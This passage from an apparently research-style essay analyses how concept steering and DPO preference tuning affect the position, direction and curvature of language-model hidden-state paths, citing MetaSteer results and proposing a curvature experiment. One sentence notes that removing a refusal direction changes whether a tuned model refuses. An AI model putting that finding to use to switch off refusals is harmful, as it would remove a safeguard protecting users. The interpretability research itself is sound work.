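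Even if the gains are real, $\delta$ measures only the difference between the end points of two replies. It doesn't describe the direction of either path, and it could be the same whether the paths were straight or crooked.

### What stays the same when a concept is steered?

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) analysed the paths themselves in *MetaSteer*. MetaSteer is a set of small adapters, trained with DPO, that makes an instruction-tuned model follow an instruction while expressing a given concept. For the path analysis, however, the researchers used responses from an existing dataset, not MetaSteer's own output.

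The dataset had 2,550 responses to 381 instructions, each written to express one of 70 concepts. Six instruction-tuned models read them. The researchers averaged the last-layer states within each sentence or line, so each point on these paths stands for a whole segment instead of a token. They then compared responses to the same instruction, with the segments in their original order and in a shuffled order:

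| Similarity of responses to the same instruction | Read in context: original | Read in context: shuffled | Read separately: original | Read separately: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Step from one segment to the next | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Change from one step to the next | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Menger curvature | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

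The steps follow the instruction. They are moderately similar when two responses answer the same question, and this similarity almost disappears when the order changes. In context, responses that share a concept have less similar steps (0.16). Position is similar in every condition, so it is little guide to the order. Curvature clearly follows the instruction only when the models process each segment separately. When they process segments in context, as they normally do, shuffling hardly lowers the similarity.

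The text itself can explain why the steps are similar. In the example responses about tools every homeowner should have, each list starts with a hammer and most continue with a screwdriver, whatever the concept. Two texts that cover the same things in the same order should produce similar steps in any competent model.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that steering can move a path while preserving some of its local dynamics. Their comparison does not include responses without a steering concept, so it can't show how much of the original path was preserved. It also includes no base models, and the similarities would be evidence about tuning only if they differed between a base model and its tuned version.

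### Position, direction and curvature

The evidence that geometry affects behaviour is strongest for position. Removing a refusal direction changes whether a tuned model refuses, and adding tracked features to a model reproduced much of what it gained from RLVR, mainly in formatting. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) comes closer to preference tuning. It froze a model's weights and used a small controller to alter a few of its hidden states during inference. The controller had at most 16,384 parameters and was competitive with DPO in three preference domains. Changing the states can therefore be enough to produce preferred behaviour, though DPO may work through different changes.

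There is also a theoretical reason to think that DPO could work without changing the path's shape. Jafari and colleagues start from the way a model compares two possible next tokens, $y^+$ and $y^-$:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}),$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_y$ is the output vector for token $y$. The most direct way to favour $y^+$ is to move $h$ along the fixed vector $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. If DPO moved every state by the same amount in one common direction, the path would shift without any change in its steps or turns. This is only an approximation, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, because the vector depends on the tokens compared. If the size of the shift varied from token to token, the shape would change too, but as a side effect.

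The evidence about direction is indirect. The direction from lower to higher reward may help select training samples, and the direction of a path's steps varies partly with the instruction. Neither finding shows that preference tuning improves replies by changing the path's direction.

The evidence on curvature is weaker still. It comes from base models and small models trained from scratch, where bending the trajectory affected next-token entropy somewhat. No experiment has changed the curvature of a preference-tuned model's trajectories and measured whether people still prefer its replies.

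The shape of a hidden-state path can't determine a model's behaviour on its own. It can matter only in combination with what the states represent. Rotating all the hidden states at a layer together would preserve the path's shape, but the later layers would receive states they were not trained to process, and the output would probably be nonsense.

It is easier to test whether a *change* in shape is necessary. One could train two copies of the same SFT model with DPO, and give one copy an extra loss that keeps its turning angles on a fixed set of texts at their original values. If both copies learned the preferences equally well, and the restricted copy's angles also stayed fixed on new texts, preference tuning would not need to change the curvature. If the restricted copy did worse, the extra loss might have blocked some other useful change. A control that restricted an unrelated property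 of the states by a similar amount would help rule that out.
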